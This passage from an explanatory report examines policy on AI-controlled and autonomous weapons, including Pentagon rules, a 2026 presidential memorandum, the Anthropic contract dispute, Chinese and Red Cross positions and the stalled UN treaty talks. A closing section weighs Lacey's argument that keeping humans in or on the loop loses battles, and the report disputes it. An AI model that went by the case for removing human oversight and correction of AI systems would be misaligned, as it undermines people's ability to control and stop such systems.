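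Officials sometimes describe the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, says the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, a phrase that never appeared in Pentagon policy. The directive requires senior officials to review most such weapons, but Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need".

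The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an updated policy directive by 3 September and a review every year after that, so new wording may already be in force. The memorandum also calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It does not specify how quickly correction must happen, or whether it must still be possible when the communications link is down.

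A defence bill approved by a U.S. Senate committee on 10 June would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate levels of human judgment, but NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't describe what that judgment would involve. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

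The government has also resisted limits set by suppliers. When Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the administration responded by cancelling the company's contracts and declaring it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that experts think the dispute helped motivate the June memorandum.

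China's stated position allows a lot of autonomy. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would not cover a model commander that people can stop. China's military newspaper insists more broadly that humans keep final authority, as Lim's count of its articles showed.

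Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended stricter rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes limiting the type of target and the area, duration and scale of use. It would allow them only where no civilians are present and a person can supervise them and switch them off in time. In August 2026, it published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026).

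Under the 2021 recommendations, a model could command robots against other robots in an empty depot, but not if it would be attacking enemy soldiers on foot or if families were sheltering there. This would avoid many of the hardest judgements about who is a fighter. It would also rule out delegated command in most towns, where many ground battles happen.

The UN talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have produced no such rules. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty because the United States, Russia and others opposed it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement or open to negotiating one. The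 United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the conference text weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m. it proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. A group of experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The Red Cross regretted the outcome, and Løvold expects states that want binding rules to pursue them elsewhere.

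### The argument that oversight loses fights

Lacey's essay makes the bluntest case against oversight. It predicts that AI will control military operations entirely, at least in the decisive early battles, and that countries that keep humans in or even on the loop will lose. The prediction depends on artificial general intelligence (models that match people at every cognitive task), which Lacey expects by 2035 at the latest. Many forecasts now put it much sooner, so needing AGI is no reason to dismiss the argument.

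In the depot example, if red's commander takes 15 seconds per decision and blue's takes 15 seconds plus a 20-second human check, red issues 13 sets of orders in a 200-second fight and blue issues five. Blue's orders are also based on older pictures. Judging by the fighting-game experiments on decision delay, blue would probably lose some fights that it would otherwise win.

But this calculation applies only to approving orders one at a time. A program needs only an instant to check an order against limits set before the fight, and a lieutenant can study the next plan while the robots carry out the current one. Lacey himself concludes that officers will need to understand war more deeply than ever, because they will have to settle their intent before the machines take over. Human judgement remains, but it comes earlier, so nobody applies it to whatever the officers failed to foresee.

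Humans are also not always slower than the models. People acted several times faster than the language models in the timed games, and a lieutenant directing five robots might decide faster than a model that needs 15 seconds. This argument will weaken as models get faster, and it already fails for a hundred robots, which no single person could direct.

Faster decisions are less useful when they are poor. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company the reporter spoke to said a human operator makes the final decision to strike, even though hesitation gets people killed in this war. These companies have a reason to present themselves as careful, and Ukraine's autonomous swarms already attack targets that a person chose beforehand.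 But the companies are under more pressure than almost anyone to remove the human, and Aero Center wants to automate more of the operator's other work.

Some defensive weapons already fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot. Warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises and can intervene, and the US directive exempts some human-supervised defensive systems from its senior review. An incoming missile is easy to recognise, contains no people and leaves only seconds to act. A red robot beside a warehouse may leave as little time, but the lieutenant cannot be as sure what a shot would hit.
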